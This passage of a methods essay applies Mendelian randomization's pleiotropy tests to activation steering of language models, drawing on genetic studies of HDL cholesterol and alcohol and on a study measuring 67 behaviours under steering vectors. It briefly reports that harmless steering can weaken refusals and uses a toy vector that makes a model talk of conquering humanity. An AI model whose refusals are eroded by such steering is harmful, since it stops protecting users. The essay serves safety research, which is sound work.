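The same thing can happen to steering data if some vectors point toward X and others away from it. In case C, reversing both signs for vectors 2, 4 and 6 changes the MR-Egger slope from 0.50 to 0.73 and reduces the intercept from 0.20 to 0.02, which is far too small to be significant. The intercept test then passes, although the MR-Egger estimate is as wrong as the IVW estimate.

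Reversing the signs of a steering vector's measured effects on paper is also not equivalent to steering in the opposite direction. If adding the vector in either direction confuses the model and thereby raises Y, the pleiotropic effect stays positive when X goes down. Experimenters should therefore measure each vector in the direction that raises X and treat the opposite direction as a separate experiment.

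**Doses.** The tests assume that effects are linear. Burgess and Thompson consider this a lesser worry in genetics, because a nonlinear effect does not create the appearance of causation where none exists. But it can make the tests indicate pleiotropy where there is none. Suppose all six vectors are valid and Y rises point for point with X until it reaches a ceiling of 0.6. The effects on Y are then 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Q is 44 on 5 degrees of freedom, and the MR-Egger intercept is 0.24, although every vector affects Y only through X. Ceilings are common in steering, since a behaviour cannot appear in more than 100% of answers. Doses at which X and Y both still rise linearly are safer.

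Another option is ModeIV, which Hartford and colleagues designed for nonlinear effects. It fits a separate curve for each instrument, finds the tightest cluster of curves at each level of the exposure, and averages the curves in that cluster. In their simulations, invalid instruments sometimes gave similar estimates by chance over part of the exposure's range, so Hartford and colleagues recommend ModeIV mainly when more than half of the instruments are likely to be valid.

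The six instruments also have to be six different vectors, rather than one vector at six doses. If the effects are linear, the changes in X and Y both scale with the dose, so the six ratio estimates are identical and every test passes, whether or not the vector affects Y through X. Varying the dose only shows whether the response is linear.

Even with different vectors, the experimenter usually subtracts the same unsteered baseline score from each steered score. If the true baseline for Y is 0.1 higher than the measured one, all six effects on Y come out 0.1 too large, which looks like a milder case C. Running the unsteered model on many more prompts than each steered model makes this error small. Burgess and Thompson also describe versions of the IVW and MR-Egger regressions that allow for correlated errors.

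**One judge for X and Y.** Steering studies often have one language model read each answer and score it for several traits. This resembles a one-sample design, in which geneticists measure the exposure and the outcome in the same people. Chance differences then affect both measurements. If a vector's test prompts happen to draw out answers high in both X and Y, its effects on both look larger than they are. In a one-sample study, weak instruments push the estimate toward the ordinary correlation between X and Y and can create false positives. *Misconceptions on the use of MR-Egger regression* (Bowden, 2017) advises against using MR-Egger in this setting. In Verbanck and colleagues' simulations, complete overlap between the samples also reduced the power to detect pleiotropy.

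The remedy is easier here than in genetics, because the experimenter can measure X on one set of prompts with one judge and Y on a different set with a different judge.

A judge may be biased as well as noisy. Suppose that X has no effect on Y, but the judge adds 0.3 points to an answer's Y score for every point of X, perhaps because it rates confident answers as more deceptive. Each of the six vectors then appears to raise Y by 0.3γ. The IVW estimate is 0.30, and Q and the MR-Egger intercept are both zero, as in case D. Using separate judges helps if the bias comes from scoring both traits together, but not if the second judge also counts X toward Y. To check for that, the experimenter can give the judge pairs of texts edited by hand to differ in X but not in Y, and see whether the Y scores stay the same.

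## HDL cholesterol and alcohol: the tests on real genetic data

Real gene variants don't come with a known answer, as the six invented vectors did, but in two cases geneticists have had a good outside check. Drug trials have tested how raising HDL cholesterol affects heart disease. For alcohol and blood pressure, the check comes from millions of people who carry the relevant variants but hardly drink.

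### HDL cholesterol and heart attacks

HDL is often called the good cholesterol because people who have more of it have fewer heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) reports that the odds of a heart attack are 38% lower for each additional standard deviation of HDL (odds ratio 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66). But low HDL often comes with obesity, high blood pressure and insulin resistance, and any of these could be the real cause.

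Voight and colleagues therefore looked for a variant that changes only HDL, and chose one in *LIPG*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carry it, and their HDL is 0.29 standard deviations higher than other people's. Carriers did not differ detectably in LDL, triglycerides (another type of fat in the blood), blood pressure, weight or diabetes. If HDL protects as strongly as the observational figure suggests, carriers should have an odds ratio of 0.87 for heart attack. Across 20 studies, with 20,913 heart attack patients and 95,407 controls, the measured odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11).

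The second instrument was a score that combined 14 common variants associated with HDL but not with LDL or triglycerides. It gave an odds ratio of 0.93 per standard deviation of HDL (0.68 to 1.26). As a positive control, Voight and colleagues also built a score for LDL, which almost everyone accepts as a cause. The LDL score gave an odds ratio of 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69), so the method could detect a real cause.

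Voight and colleagues tested 15 HDL variants one at a time. Six lowered the risk of a heart attack, and all six also changed LDL, triglycerides or both.

Such overlap is normal, because many of these genes affect enzymes that process several kinds of fat particle. Thomas, Wei and Tall (2021), in *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease*, examined 202 HDL variants and found that 47% also affect triglycerides, 18% affect LDL, and 31% affect body mass index, diabetes or blood pressure. Only 36% had none of these effects, and even some of those probably affect the other traits, since the group had more near-significant associations with them than expected by chance. Six variants remained after a filter strict enough to remove those associations.

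### The pleiotropy tests applied to HDL

In their 2016 paper on the weighted median, Bowden and colleagues applied the tests to data on 185 variants that affect blood fats. The IVW estimate from every variant associated with HDL was an odds ratio of 0.78 per standard deviation, apparently strong evidence that HDL protects the heart. The weighted median estimate was 0.93 and the MR-Egger estimate was 0.99, and neither was distinguishable from no effect. The MR-Egger intercept differed significantly from zero, a sign of pleiotropy. For LDL, all the methods indicated a harmful effect.

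There are three reasons to doubt the tests' apparent success here. The ordinary median, which gives every variant equal weight, was 0.77, almost the same as the IVW estimate. The confidence interval for MR-Egger runs from 0.79 to 1.24, so it doesn't exclude a fairly large benefit. MR-Egger also requires the InSIDE assumption, which Bowden and colleagues doubt in this case. Many HDL variants change LDL and triglycerides roughly in proportion to their effect on HDL, as the hidden trait U did in case D, so MR-Egger may have given a reasonable answer even though its assumption was violated.

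Unlike U, LDL and triglycerides are easy to measure. *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions* (Burgess, Freitag and colleagues, 2014) estimated the effects of all three fats together from the same 185 variants. The odds ratio for HDL was 0.90 (0.82 to 0.97), still a benefit, but much smaller than the IVW estimate. Removing 23 variants associated with blood pressure or body mass index barely changed this odds ratio.

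The variants still disagreed far more than chance would explain (p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁸). Dropping the 24 worst outliers left the estimate at 0.91, but dropping 42 moved it to 0.94, which was no longer significant. Thomas and colleagues later repeated the multivariable analysis with much more data and found 0.86 (0.82 to 0.91). Their multivariable version of MR-Egger gave 0.89, and its intercept showed no sign of further pleiotropy.

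So most of the apparent benefit in the simple analysis came from LDL and triglycerides. Whether HDL accounts for the rest depends on the method.

### The *LIPG* result changed with more data

For years the *LIPG* variant was the clearest evidence against a protective effect of HDL. Voight and colleagues had a 90% chance of detecting the 13% reduction in risk that the observational figure predicted. But Burgess and colleagues calculated that the same study had less than a 10% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 0.90 per standard deviation, which is about what their own analysis found. The chance was so low because carriers' HDL is only 0.29 standard deviations higher. The interval of 0.88 to 1.11 for carriers therefore converts roughly to 0.64 to 1.43 for a full standard deviation, which only just excludes the observational estimate of 0.62.

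Thomas and colleagues looked up the same variant in data on 122,733 patients with coronary artery disease and 424,528 controls. The odds ratio was now 0.90 per copy (0.86 to 0.95). Per standard deviation of HDL, it was 0.64, almost the same as the observational estimate.

The variant also has side effects. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* links it to higher triglycerides in data on hundreds of thousands of people, though an earlier analysis of about 25,000 people had found no significant association. Thomas and colleagues add that *LIPG* variants that raise HDL also raise LDL to a lesser extent. Both side effects should make heart disease more likely, so they can't explain why carriers have less of it. But the triglyceride result shows that finding no side effects in a small sample is weak evidence that an instrument has none. The same applies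 to a steering vector that a researcher has checked on a few dozen prompts.

This doesn't show that higher HDL is generally protective, because other genes give the opposite result. Thomas and colleagues found that variants in *LCAT* and *LIPC* that raise HDL also raise the risk of coronary artery disease. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes a rare variant in *SCARB1* that does the same, and variants in *ABCA1* that lower HDL without increasing the risk.

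| Analysis | Odds ratio per standard deviation of HDL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observational (Voight and colleagues) | 0.62 | 0.58–0.66 |
| Score of 14 variants (Voight and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.68–1.26 |
| IVW (Bowden and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.68–0.89 |
| Weighted median (Bowden and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.81–1.07 |
| MR-Egger (Bowden and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.79–1.24 |
| Multivariable, 185 variants (Burgess and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.82–0.97 |
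| Multivariable, 343 variants (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *LIPG* variant alone (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.51–0.80 |
| *LCAT* variants alone (Thomas and colleagues) | 1.28 | 1.19–1.37 |
| *LIPC* variants alone (Thomas and colleagues) | 1.28 | 1.13–1.44 |

Thomas and colleagues suggest that the amount of cholesterol in HDL is only a proxy for how well HDL carries cholesterol away from the artery walls, which may be what protects the heart. The *LIPG* variant may improve this transport, whereas variants in *LCAT* and *LIPC* load more cholesterol into HDL without improving its transport.

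If that is right, there is no single effect of HDL cholesterol to estimate. Cochran's Q would be large even if no variant had any effect on LDL or triglycerides, because "higher HDL" means something different for each gene. Q can't distinguish this from an ordinary second route. The same could happen with steering vectors for a broad trait such as honesty, if one vector makes the model express uncertainty and another stops it from flattering the user.

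### What the drug trials add

Voight and colleagues point to two treatments that raised HDL without the expected benefit. Hormone replacement therapy did not reduce heart attacks. Niacin, added to a statin in the AIM-HIGH trial, raised HDL and lowered triglycerides but did not reduce cardiovascular events. *CANHEART*, a review of the evidence on HDL, adds that drugs that inhibit the protein CETP had failed in several large trials by the time it was written.

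These failures are strong evidence against the claim that anything that raises HDL protects the heart, but weaker evidence against a small effect, because a variant changes HDL for life and a trial lasts only a few years. According to Burgess and colleagues, genetic data predict that lowering LDL by 30% would cut the risk of coronary artery disease by 67%, yet five years of statins, which lower LDL by about that much, cut it by only 27%. If the lifelong effect of HDL is 9% per standard deviation, a trial could easily be too short to detect it.

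A successful trial of a CETP inhibitor would have been hard to interpret too. Voight and colleagues note that both the drugs and the natural variants in the *CETP* gene raise HDL and lower LDL. Randomly assigning people to a drug doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

### Alcohol and blood pressure

The body breaks alcohol down into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and then clears it with the enzyme ALDH2. Many people in East Asia carry a variant of the *ALDH2* gene that makes the enzyme work poorly. When they drink, acetaldehyde builds up and causes flushing, nausea and headaches, so they drink less.

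In *Alcohol Intake and Blood Pressure* (2008), Chen, Davey Smith and colleagues combined five studies of *ALDH2* and blood pressure with 7,658 participants, most of them Japanese. In the two largest studies, men with two normal copies of the gene drank about 20–30 grams of alcohol a day, men with one drank 10–15 grams, and men with none drank 0–2 grams. Systolic blood pressure was 7.44 mmHg higher in men with two normal copies than in men with none (5.39 to 9.49), and 4.24 mmHg higher in men with one than in men with none (2.18 to 6.31). Using the variant as an instrument, they estimated that each extra gram of alcohol a day raises systolic pressure by 0.24 mmHg.

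The women in these studies can be used to check whether the variant affects blood pressure other than through drinking. They drank very little whatever their genotype, and their blood pressure did not differ by genotype. If the variant had such an effect, it should have appeared in women too.

Millwood, Walters and colleagues (2019), in *Conventional and genetic evidence on alcohol and vascular disease aetiology*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in the China Kadoorie Biobank, a study of about 513,000 adults. A third of the men drank in most weeks, but only 2% of the women did. Millwood and colleagues used the *ALDH2* variant and another in *ADH1B*, a gene for an enzyme that turns alcohol into acetaldehyde. They sorted about 161,000 people into six groups by genotype and region, according to how much men with that combination drank. They put women into the same groups, regardless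 of what the women themselves drank. The table compares the genetic effects per 280 grams of alcohol a week, roughly four drinks a day, as consumed by the men:

| Outcome | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | +4.3 (3.7 to 4.9) | −0.6 (−1.0 to −0.1) |
| HDL cholesterol (mmol/L) | +0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |
| Ischaemic stroke (relative risk) | 1.27 (1.13 to 1.43) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
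| Brain haemorrhage (relative risk) | 1.58 (1.36 to 1.84) | 0.96 (0.82 to 1.12) |
| Heart attack (relative risk) | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) |

The women in the study had thousands of strokes, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the lack of an effect. In the same comparison, alcohol raises HDL in men without clearly reducing heart attacks, but it has too many other effects for this to be much evidence about HDL.

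The genotypes that make men drink more were associated with slightly lower blood pressure in women. *Examining the causal association between moderate alcohol consumption and cardiovascular risk factors*, a study of the Taiwan Biobank, also found an effect in this direction in women when it used *ALDH2* as the instrument. *Exploring causal associations of alcohol with cardiovascular and metabolic risk factors*, a smaller study from Nantong in China, found no strong evidence of any effect in women. The genotypes may lower blood pressure slightly through a second route other than drinking. If this route works equally in men, it hides part of the effect of drinking, and subtracting the women's figure from the men's raises the estimate from 4.3 to 4.9 mmHg.

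The Taiwanese study reported its result for women as an effect of drinking. This is risky in a group where almost nobody drinks, because the instrument is then weak, and a weak instrument magnifies the bias from any second route to the outcome. In a group without the exposure, it is better to look directly at the instrument's effect on the outcome.

### Second routes that need alcohol

Chen and colleagues write that any pleiotropic effect would show up in both sexes, but this is true only of effects that occur without alcohol. The defective ALDH2 enzyme also gives a person more acetaldehyde from each drink, and acetaldehyde widens blood vessels. This effect would not appear in women who don't drink.

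Chen and colleagues have a separate argument against the acetaldehyde explanation. People with one defective copy still drink moderately but clear acetaldehyde slowly, so on average they have the highest acetaldehyde levels. If acetaldehyde explained the results, they should have the lowest blood pressure. Their blood pressure was in the middle, as expected from the amount they drink.

The *ADH1B* variant may have a similar complication. Men with two alcohol-tolerant copies of *ALDH2* drank about 120 grams more alcohol a week than men with one, but for *ADH1B* the difference was only about 51 grams. Yet the relative risk of stroke was 1.19 in both comparisons, so the ratio estimate (on the log scale) is more than twice as large for *ADH1B*. Millwood and colleagues say this may be chance, or may arise because the *ADH1B* variant also removes alcohol from the blood faster, which lowers exposure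 even among men who drink the same amount. A comparison with non-drinking women can't detect this either, but a comparison between two instruments can.

### Looking where the exposure cannot vary

The general test is to find a setting where the instrument can't change the exposure and check whether it still changes the outcome. If it does, the instrument must affect the outcome through a route other than the exposure.

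The setting must not depend on the instrument, so comparing genotypes only among men who don't drink would be a mistake. Most men with the defective variant avoid alcohol because it makes them feel ill, whereas a man with the normal gene who doesn't drink may have stopped because of poor health. The two groups would then differ in health for reasons unrelated to the variant's own effects. Comparing men with women avoids this problem because *ALDH2* doesn't affect a person's sex.

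With steering, an experimenter can run the test either by using prompts on which the target trait can't appear or by holding the trait fixed while adding the vector. For the Quanquer vector, the experimenter could ask the model to choose between two policies toward humanity and answer with a single letter, which leaves no room to discuss quantum mechanics. If the steered model still chose conquest, that would show it can do so without first talking about quantum mechanics.

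The model might still be "interested" in quantum mechanics internally. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to hold an internal measure of the interest at its unsteered value. Holding the activation fixed along the steering vector, at the layer where the vector is added, would undo the steering, so the measure has to come from a later layer and different data. A later section describes experiments on emotion vectors that block a suspected route.

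The invented vectors from the previous section show why this is useful. In case D, every statistical test passed even though the hidden trait U made the estimate five times too high. Suppose the experimenter holds X fixed but lets U change. Vector 6, which normally raises Y by 0.60, would then raise it by 0.48, all through U. That is almost ten times the standard error. Dividing the remaining 0.12 of the vector's usual effect on Y by its usual effect on X, 1.2, gives 0.1, the true effect of X on Y. In case C, each vector would still add its constant 0.2 to Y, and in case A, where all vectors were valid, Y would not change.

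This works only if the second route can still operate, as the acetaldehyde example shows. If a one-letter answer also keeps the model from adopting the Quanquer character, the talk of conquest will disappear and the experimenter will wrongly attribute that talk to the interest in quantum mechanics. Y must also be able to change on the chosen prompts, which the experimenter can check with another vector known to affect Y.

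### How common the problem is

When Verbanck and colleagues applied MR-PRESSO to a wide range of traits and diseases, they detected horizontal pleiotropy in over 48% of the statistically significant causal relationships. The average distortion in the causal estimates ranged from −131% to 201%, and a distortion beyond −100% reverses the direction of the estimated effect. Pleiotropy also created false positives in up to 10% of relationships. In their 2018 review, Hemani and colleagues call pleiotropy "likely widespread in the human genome".

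The 48% figure could be too low, because MR-PRESSO misses pleiotropy that all the variants share. But the figure may also include cases like HDL, where variants give different estimates partly because they change different things that share a name.

A failed test also doesn't mean that the exposure is harmless. *The MR-Base platform supports systematic causal inference across the human phenome* tests the effect of LDL on heart disease, which drug trials have confirmed. There was strong evidence that the variants' effect estimates differed (p = 5 × 10⁻⁷), and the MR-Egger intercept was negative. A researcher who rejected every exposure that failed such a test would have wrongly rejected LDL.

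### Negative-control outcomes

Another check leaves the exposure free to vary but uses a negative-control outcome, which is one the exposure can't plausibly affect. If the instruments are still associated with that outcome, they probably affect it by another route, or the study has some other bias. For instance, variants that supposedly affect health only through adult drinking should not predict a person's own birth weight once the analysis accounts for the mother's genes.

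For a steering vector meant to make a model more polite, the experimenter might test whether the model can still copy a string of digits. Politeness shouldn't affect copying, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that the vector damages the model more generally. This would be a good way to detect the constant disturbance in case C. It would not help with case D unless U also affected copying, and a character such as Quanquer probably wouldn't affect it. An unchanged control outcome is therefore evidence only against second routes that would have changed it.

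### When the tests become a ritual

Anyone can now run most of these tests in minutes on public data. Hemani, Stender and colleagues counted about 16,000 papers that mention the method in their title or abstract, and judged the large majority of roughly a hundred of the most recent to show signs of low quality (*The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies*, 2025). One automated platform's yearly users had risen from about 20,000 in 2020 to 150,000. Searches per user had also risen sharply, which Hemani and colleagues take as a hint that some people try many pairs of traits and report those that come out significant. Some of the papers come from paper mills, companies that sell ready-made research.

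In a formulaic paper, researchers typically pick two traits, run the IVW estimate and add a few sensitivity tests. Burgess, Woolf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization* that many such papers are flawed before any statistics are run. They note that researchers could easily find variants that predict chopstick use in a Western population, but those variants would mostly reflect ancestry and social background, and no sensitivity test could make them valid instruments for chopstick use.

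Burgess and colleagues also describe a case in which the variants are valid but the researcher names the wrong exposure. Variants in the gene *IL6R* change inflammatory signalling, which affects both heart disease and the blood level of C-reactive protein. A researcher who treats C-reactive protein as the exposure will find an apparent effect on heart disease, although the protein is probably not a cause. As in case D, tests that look for disagreement could miss this mistake.

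Burgess and colleagues recommend choosing variants in genes with a known biological link to the exposure wherever possible. They also recommend several kinds of check, including positive and negative controls, but say that none is foolproof. They consider alcohol a good example because researchers studying it have combined variants with a known function, a comparison with women, several pleiotropy tests and adjustments for smoking.

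For a steering vector, the equivalent of a known biological link would be independent evidence of what the vector changes inside the model. Steering research is also at least as easy to automate as Mendelian randomization.

Journals have responded with stricter rules. Skrivankova, Richmond and colleagues (2021) had already published a reporting guideline, *Strengthening the reporting of observational studies in epidemiology using mendelian randomisation (STROBE-MR)*. *Expectations for papers performing Mendelian randomization analyses* (Williams, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sets out what *PLOS Genetics* expects. Hemani and colleagues, writing for the *European Journal of Epidemiology*, say that the journal will not send a paper to reviewers without a completed STROBE-MR checklist. They also want authors to submit their code, explain why the variant is a fair stand-in for changing the exposure,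 and combine the genetic results with other kinds of evidence. Hemani and colleagues admit that authors can fill in the checklist carelessly or dishonestly, but say that comparing it with the paper often exposes serious problems.

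## Sixty-seven behaviours measured under every steering vector

Most steering studies measure too few vectors or too few behaviours for the genetic tests. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured enough of both in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built about 50 working vectors for each of three small open models and scored every steered answer for 67 behaviours. They aimed to predict side effects before steering and did not use the genetic tests, but their results have the form the tests require.

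### Building the matrix

The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, giving minimal answers and refusing borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and used the difference of means as the steering vector. They added this vector at a single middle layer of Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B or Qwen2.5-7B.

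A change in behaviour can be observed only on prompts where that behaviour could appear. Prompts asking for short stories, for example, would not show whether a model had become better at debugging. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight."), broken code, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and requests that might be harmful.

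For each vector, they found the widest range of doses, from negative to positive, at which the model still wrote normal text. They then ran all 96 prompts at five doses within that range, sampling four answers per prompt at each dose. The 67 vectors produced about 128,000 answers per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer on every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j against the dose of vector i. The average slope over all prompts is one entry in a matrix:

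M(i, j) = average over prompts of the slope of behaviour j's score against the dose of vector i

They then multiplied each entry by the width of the vector's dose range, so an effect of 0.5 means the score rises by half a point between the strongest push away from behaviour i and the strongest push toward it.

A straight line is reasonable only for moderate doses. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and found that as the dose increased, the intended trait grew stronger and then weakened, while the answers steadily became less coherent. Ong and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by using narrower dose ranges. A test still rejected the straight line for 12% to 23% of prompts, against 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was small.

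Ong and colleagues dropped vectors that did not reliably change their own behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They still scored the behaviours those vectors were meant to change. This filter amounts to a check of the relevance condition.

Each Gemma model has 3,432 vector-behaviour pairs, so a 5% significance threshold would produce about 170 false positives if no vector had any side effects. Ong and colleagues used a stricter threshold, chosen so that only about 5% of the effects they report should be false. In a small check, random vectors at 7.5 times the normal dose changed scores by only about 0.007 points. A second judge from another model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored a subset of the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.

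The comparison with human judgement is weaker. One researcher rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement met the team's preset standard for only four. Initiative and example generation, which appear in most of the strongest effects, did not meet it.

### One axis behind many side effects

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
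| Significant side effects, of all pairs tested | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance along the largest axis | 64% | 64% | 65% |
| Effective dimensions | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Pairs with opposite signs in the two directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance explained by the best similarity measure | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| Forecasts with the correct sign | 68% | 78% | 71% |

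A typical vector significantly changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours, but the number varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative (making suggestions the user didn't ask for) changed 36 behaviours, and the vector for detecting harmful intent changed nine.

Most of the variation lies along a single axis from elaborate to terse answers. Vectors that push a model toward the elaborate end make it show more initiative, give more examples and build up explanations step by step. They also make it less punchy and less inclined to give minimal answers.

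To count how many independent patterns the matrix contains, Ong and colleagues used the participation ratio:

PR = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

Each σ is a singular value of the matrix and measures the strength of one pattern. PR is 1 if a single pattern accounts for everything and 10 if ten patterns are equally strong. Shuffling the matrix's entries raised PR from 4.6–4.9 to 23–26.

Ong and colleagues computed the 4.6 from a matrix rescaled so that every behaviour varied equally, but they computed the 64% without that rescaling. The formula for PR implies that no pattern can carry more than 47% of the variance when PR is 4.6. Part of the 64% must therefore arise because some behaviours react more strongly than others to almost any vector.

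The axis could be an artefact of the judge, if the judge gives long answers high scores on many behaviours. Ong and colleagues give two good arguments against this. In unsteered answers, the largest pattern in the same judge's scores explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. And when they corrected the scores for answer length, the axis remained just as dominant. Still, the more a vector lengthens answers, the further it tends to lie toward the elaborate end of the axis (a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94).

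A similar pattern appears without steering vectors. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked models to answer in one of 12 styles and had a judge compare each answer with a neutral one. The effects of each style on the others grouped largely by answer length. Concise answers seemed more expert than neutral ones in only 26% of comparisons. The researchers then tried to repair this in Llama 3 by adding a steering vector for expertise. The share of comparisons in which concise answers seemed more expert rose from 28% to 66%, but the share in which they seemed more concise fell from 81% to 37%.

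Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects in Ong and colleagues' matrices came mostly from patterns other than the axis. In the Gemma models, this was especially true of effects on safety behaviours, whereas in Qwen, strictness about refusals largely followed the axis. Ong and colleagues also cite several studies in which harmless steering weakened refusals.

### Effects that reverse with the direction

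In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, the two effects have opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. Almost all of these pairs passed a stricter test of both signs together.

Such a pair is compatible with real causation, because the effect of X on Y can differ in sign from the effect of Y on X. For example, a thorough answer may mention more doubts, while an answer that dwells on doubts may have less room for everything else.

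The elaborate–terse axis cannot produce these reversals by itself. Suppose that every effect were the product of two numbers, M(i, j) = a(i) × b(j), where a(i) is how far vector i pushes the model along the axis and b(j) is how strongly behaviour j responds. Then

M(i, j) × M(j, i) = M(i, i) × M(j, j)

Every working vector raises its own behaviour, so the right-hand side is positive, and M(i, j) and M(j, i) must have the same sign. The pairs with opposite signs must therefore involve at least one other pattern. This derivation is new, but it uses only Ong and colleagues' definitions.

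The reversals also limit the common practice of assuming that similar steering vectors have similar effects. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its value doesn't depend on the order of the two vectors, so it can't predict differences between how steering thoroughness affects uncertainty and how steering uncertainty affects thoroughness. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal, so low similarity is no evidence that a vector is safe.

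Similarity between vectors may be more informative in narrower domains. *Steering Geometry* (2026) compared seven methods of steering toward human values. When the arrangement of the vectors better matched psychological theories of how values relate, steering toward one value was more likely to strengthen compatible values and suppress opposing ones.

### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. It needs a steering vector for the behaviour that the experimenter wants to change, but only a probe for the behaviour that might change as a result. A probe is a simple formula that estimates the judge's score from the model's activations. The method works in three steps:

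1. Collect one or two thousand unsteered answers, and train a probe r(j) for each behaviour on activations four or five layers after the point where the vector will go in.
2. From the same answers, learn a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. Ong and colleagues call it a propagation map.
3. Multiply the steering vector by W to estimate what it will have become by the later layer, and apply the probe to the result.

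The predicted side effect is

M̂(i, j) = r(j) · W v(i)

A positive number means steering should strengthen behaviour j. Ong and colleagues tested the method on behaviours whose side effects they had kept out of its training. Among the 10% of predictions with the largest magnitude, 68% to 78% had the correct sign. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

That is a useful but modest improvement. Plain cosine similarity had the correct sign in 66% to 75% of its top tenth, and the difference between it and the forecast was too small to rule out chance. However, cosine similarity can't be used for behaviours without a working vector. The forecast's top tenth also contained only about a fifth of the largest side effects. Knowing which behaviours usually react strongly to steering was a better guide to size than the forecast.

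The probes seem to be what limits the predictions' accuracy, because the predictions improved little when Ong and colleagues replaced the estimated change in activations with the real one. Experimenters can therefore use the forecast to decide which behaviours to check first, but they still need to check them. The forecast also predicts only the total effect on behaviour j and doesn't distinguish between the routes that produce it.

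### Two columns as an instrument data set

Any two columns of the matrix can serve as data for Mendelian randomization. This is a new proposal, which Ong and colleagues did not make. For example, to test whether showing more initiative makes a model give more examples, we can use initiative as the exposure and example generation as the outcome. Each vector is an instrument. Its entry in the initiative column is its effect on the exposure, and its entry in the example column is its effect on the outcome. The standard errors come from the variation between prompts.

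The vector for example generation must be excluded because it was built to change the outcome directly. That leaves at most 51 vectors for Gemma-3-4B, and fewer if any of them barely change initiative.

Cochran's Q would be large if the ratio of the change in example generation to the change in initiative differed widely across these vectors. As with HDL, the cause could be that some vectors also affect example generation by a route that bypasses initiative, or that different vectors change different things that the judge scores as initiative.

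The MR-Egger intercept would test whether the vectors raise example generation, on average, by an amount unrelated to how much they raise initiative. Vectors that lower initiative, such as the one for minimal answers, would first need the signs of both effects reversed. That was risky in the general case, but it is legitimate here because each line covers negative and positive doses, so reversing a vector just reverses the slope.

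However, this method misses any disturbance that raises Y in both steering directions. Scores then rise at both ends of the dose range, so the fitted line stays flat and neither the matrix nor the intercept would show the effect.

#### Why a clean result would reassure little

If every effect followed the elaborate–terse axis exactly, each vector's ratio estimate for exposure X and outcome Y would be

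a(i)b(Y) / a(i)b(X) = b(Y) / b(X)

The vector's strength cancels out, so all the ratios are equal. Q and the MR-Egger intercept would both be zero even if initiative had no effect on examples. This is the correlated pleiotropy of case D, with elaborateness as the hidden trait.

The same pattern would appear if initiative caused the other behaviours on the axis, but a general tendency to elaborate is a simpler explanation. Most pairs of behaviours that affect each other do so with the same sign in both directions. Without a shared cause, initiative and the use of examples would have to cause each other, and so would the behaviours in a great many other pairs.

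Q would probably be large for most pairs. After the main axis is removed, the median size of a significant effect in Gemma-3-4B is still 0.08 points. Ong and colleagues could typically detect effects down to about 0.10, which implies standard errors of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so most of the remaining effects are too large to be noise. Q would be small mainly for pairs of behaviours that both follow the axis closely, where a hidden common cause is most plausible.

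The 51 vectors are also less useful than 51 independent instruments would be, because they differ from one another in only about five main ways. In Bowden and colleagues' simulations, the intercept test gained power from extra variants, but each of those variants had its own pleiotropic effect.

A better analysis would measure the suspected hidden trait. Answer length is easy to record and closely tracks a vector's position on the axis, so a multivariable regression could include each vector's effect on length alongside its effect on initiative. Collinearity would make the two hard to separate. If initiative followed the axis exactly, length would account for roughly 86% of the variation in the vectors' effects on initiative (0.93 squared), leaving only 14% to distinguish them. The most helpful vectors would change initiative but not length, for example by making the model replace part of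 its answer with a suggestion.

Both columns also come from the same answers and the same judge. Measuring initiative on half of the prompts in each set and example generation on the other half would at least draw the two columns from different answers, but the standard errors would be larger.

*One-Sample Mendelian Randomization and Instrumental Variable Analyses in R and Stata* (2026) notes that the three instrument conditions do not determine the size of an effect by themselves. Even if every vector acts only through initiative, each method needs another assumption, for instance that the instrument does not alter how strongly the exposure acts on the outcome. The minimal-answer vector could easily violate this last assumption, because a model that writes one sentence has no room for examples however much initiative it shows.

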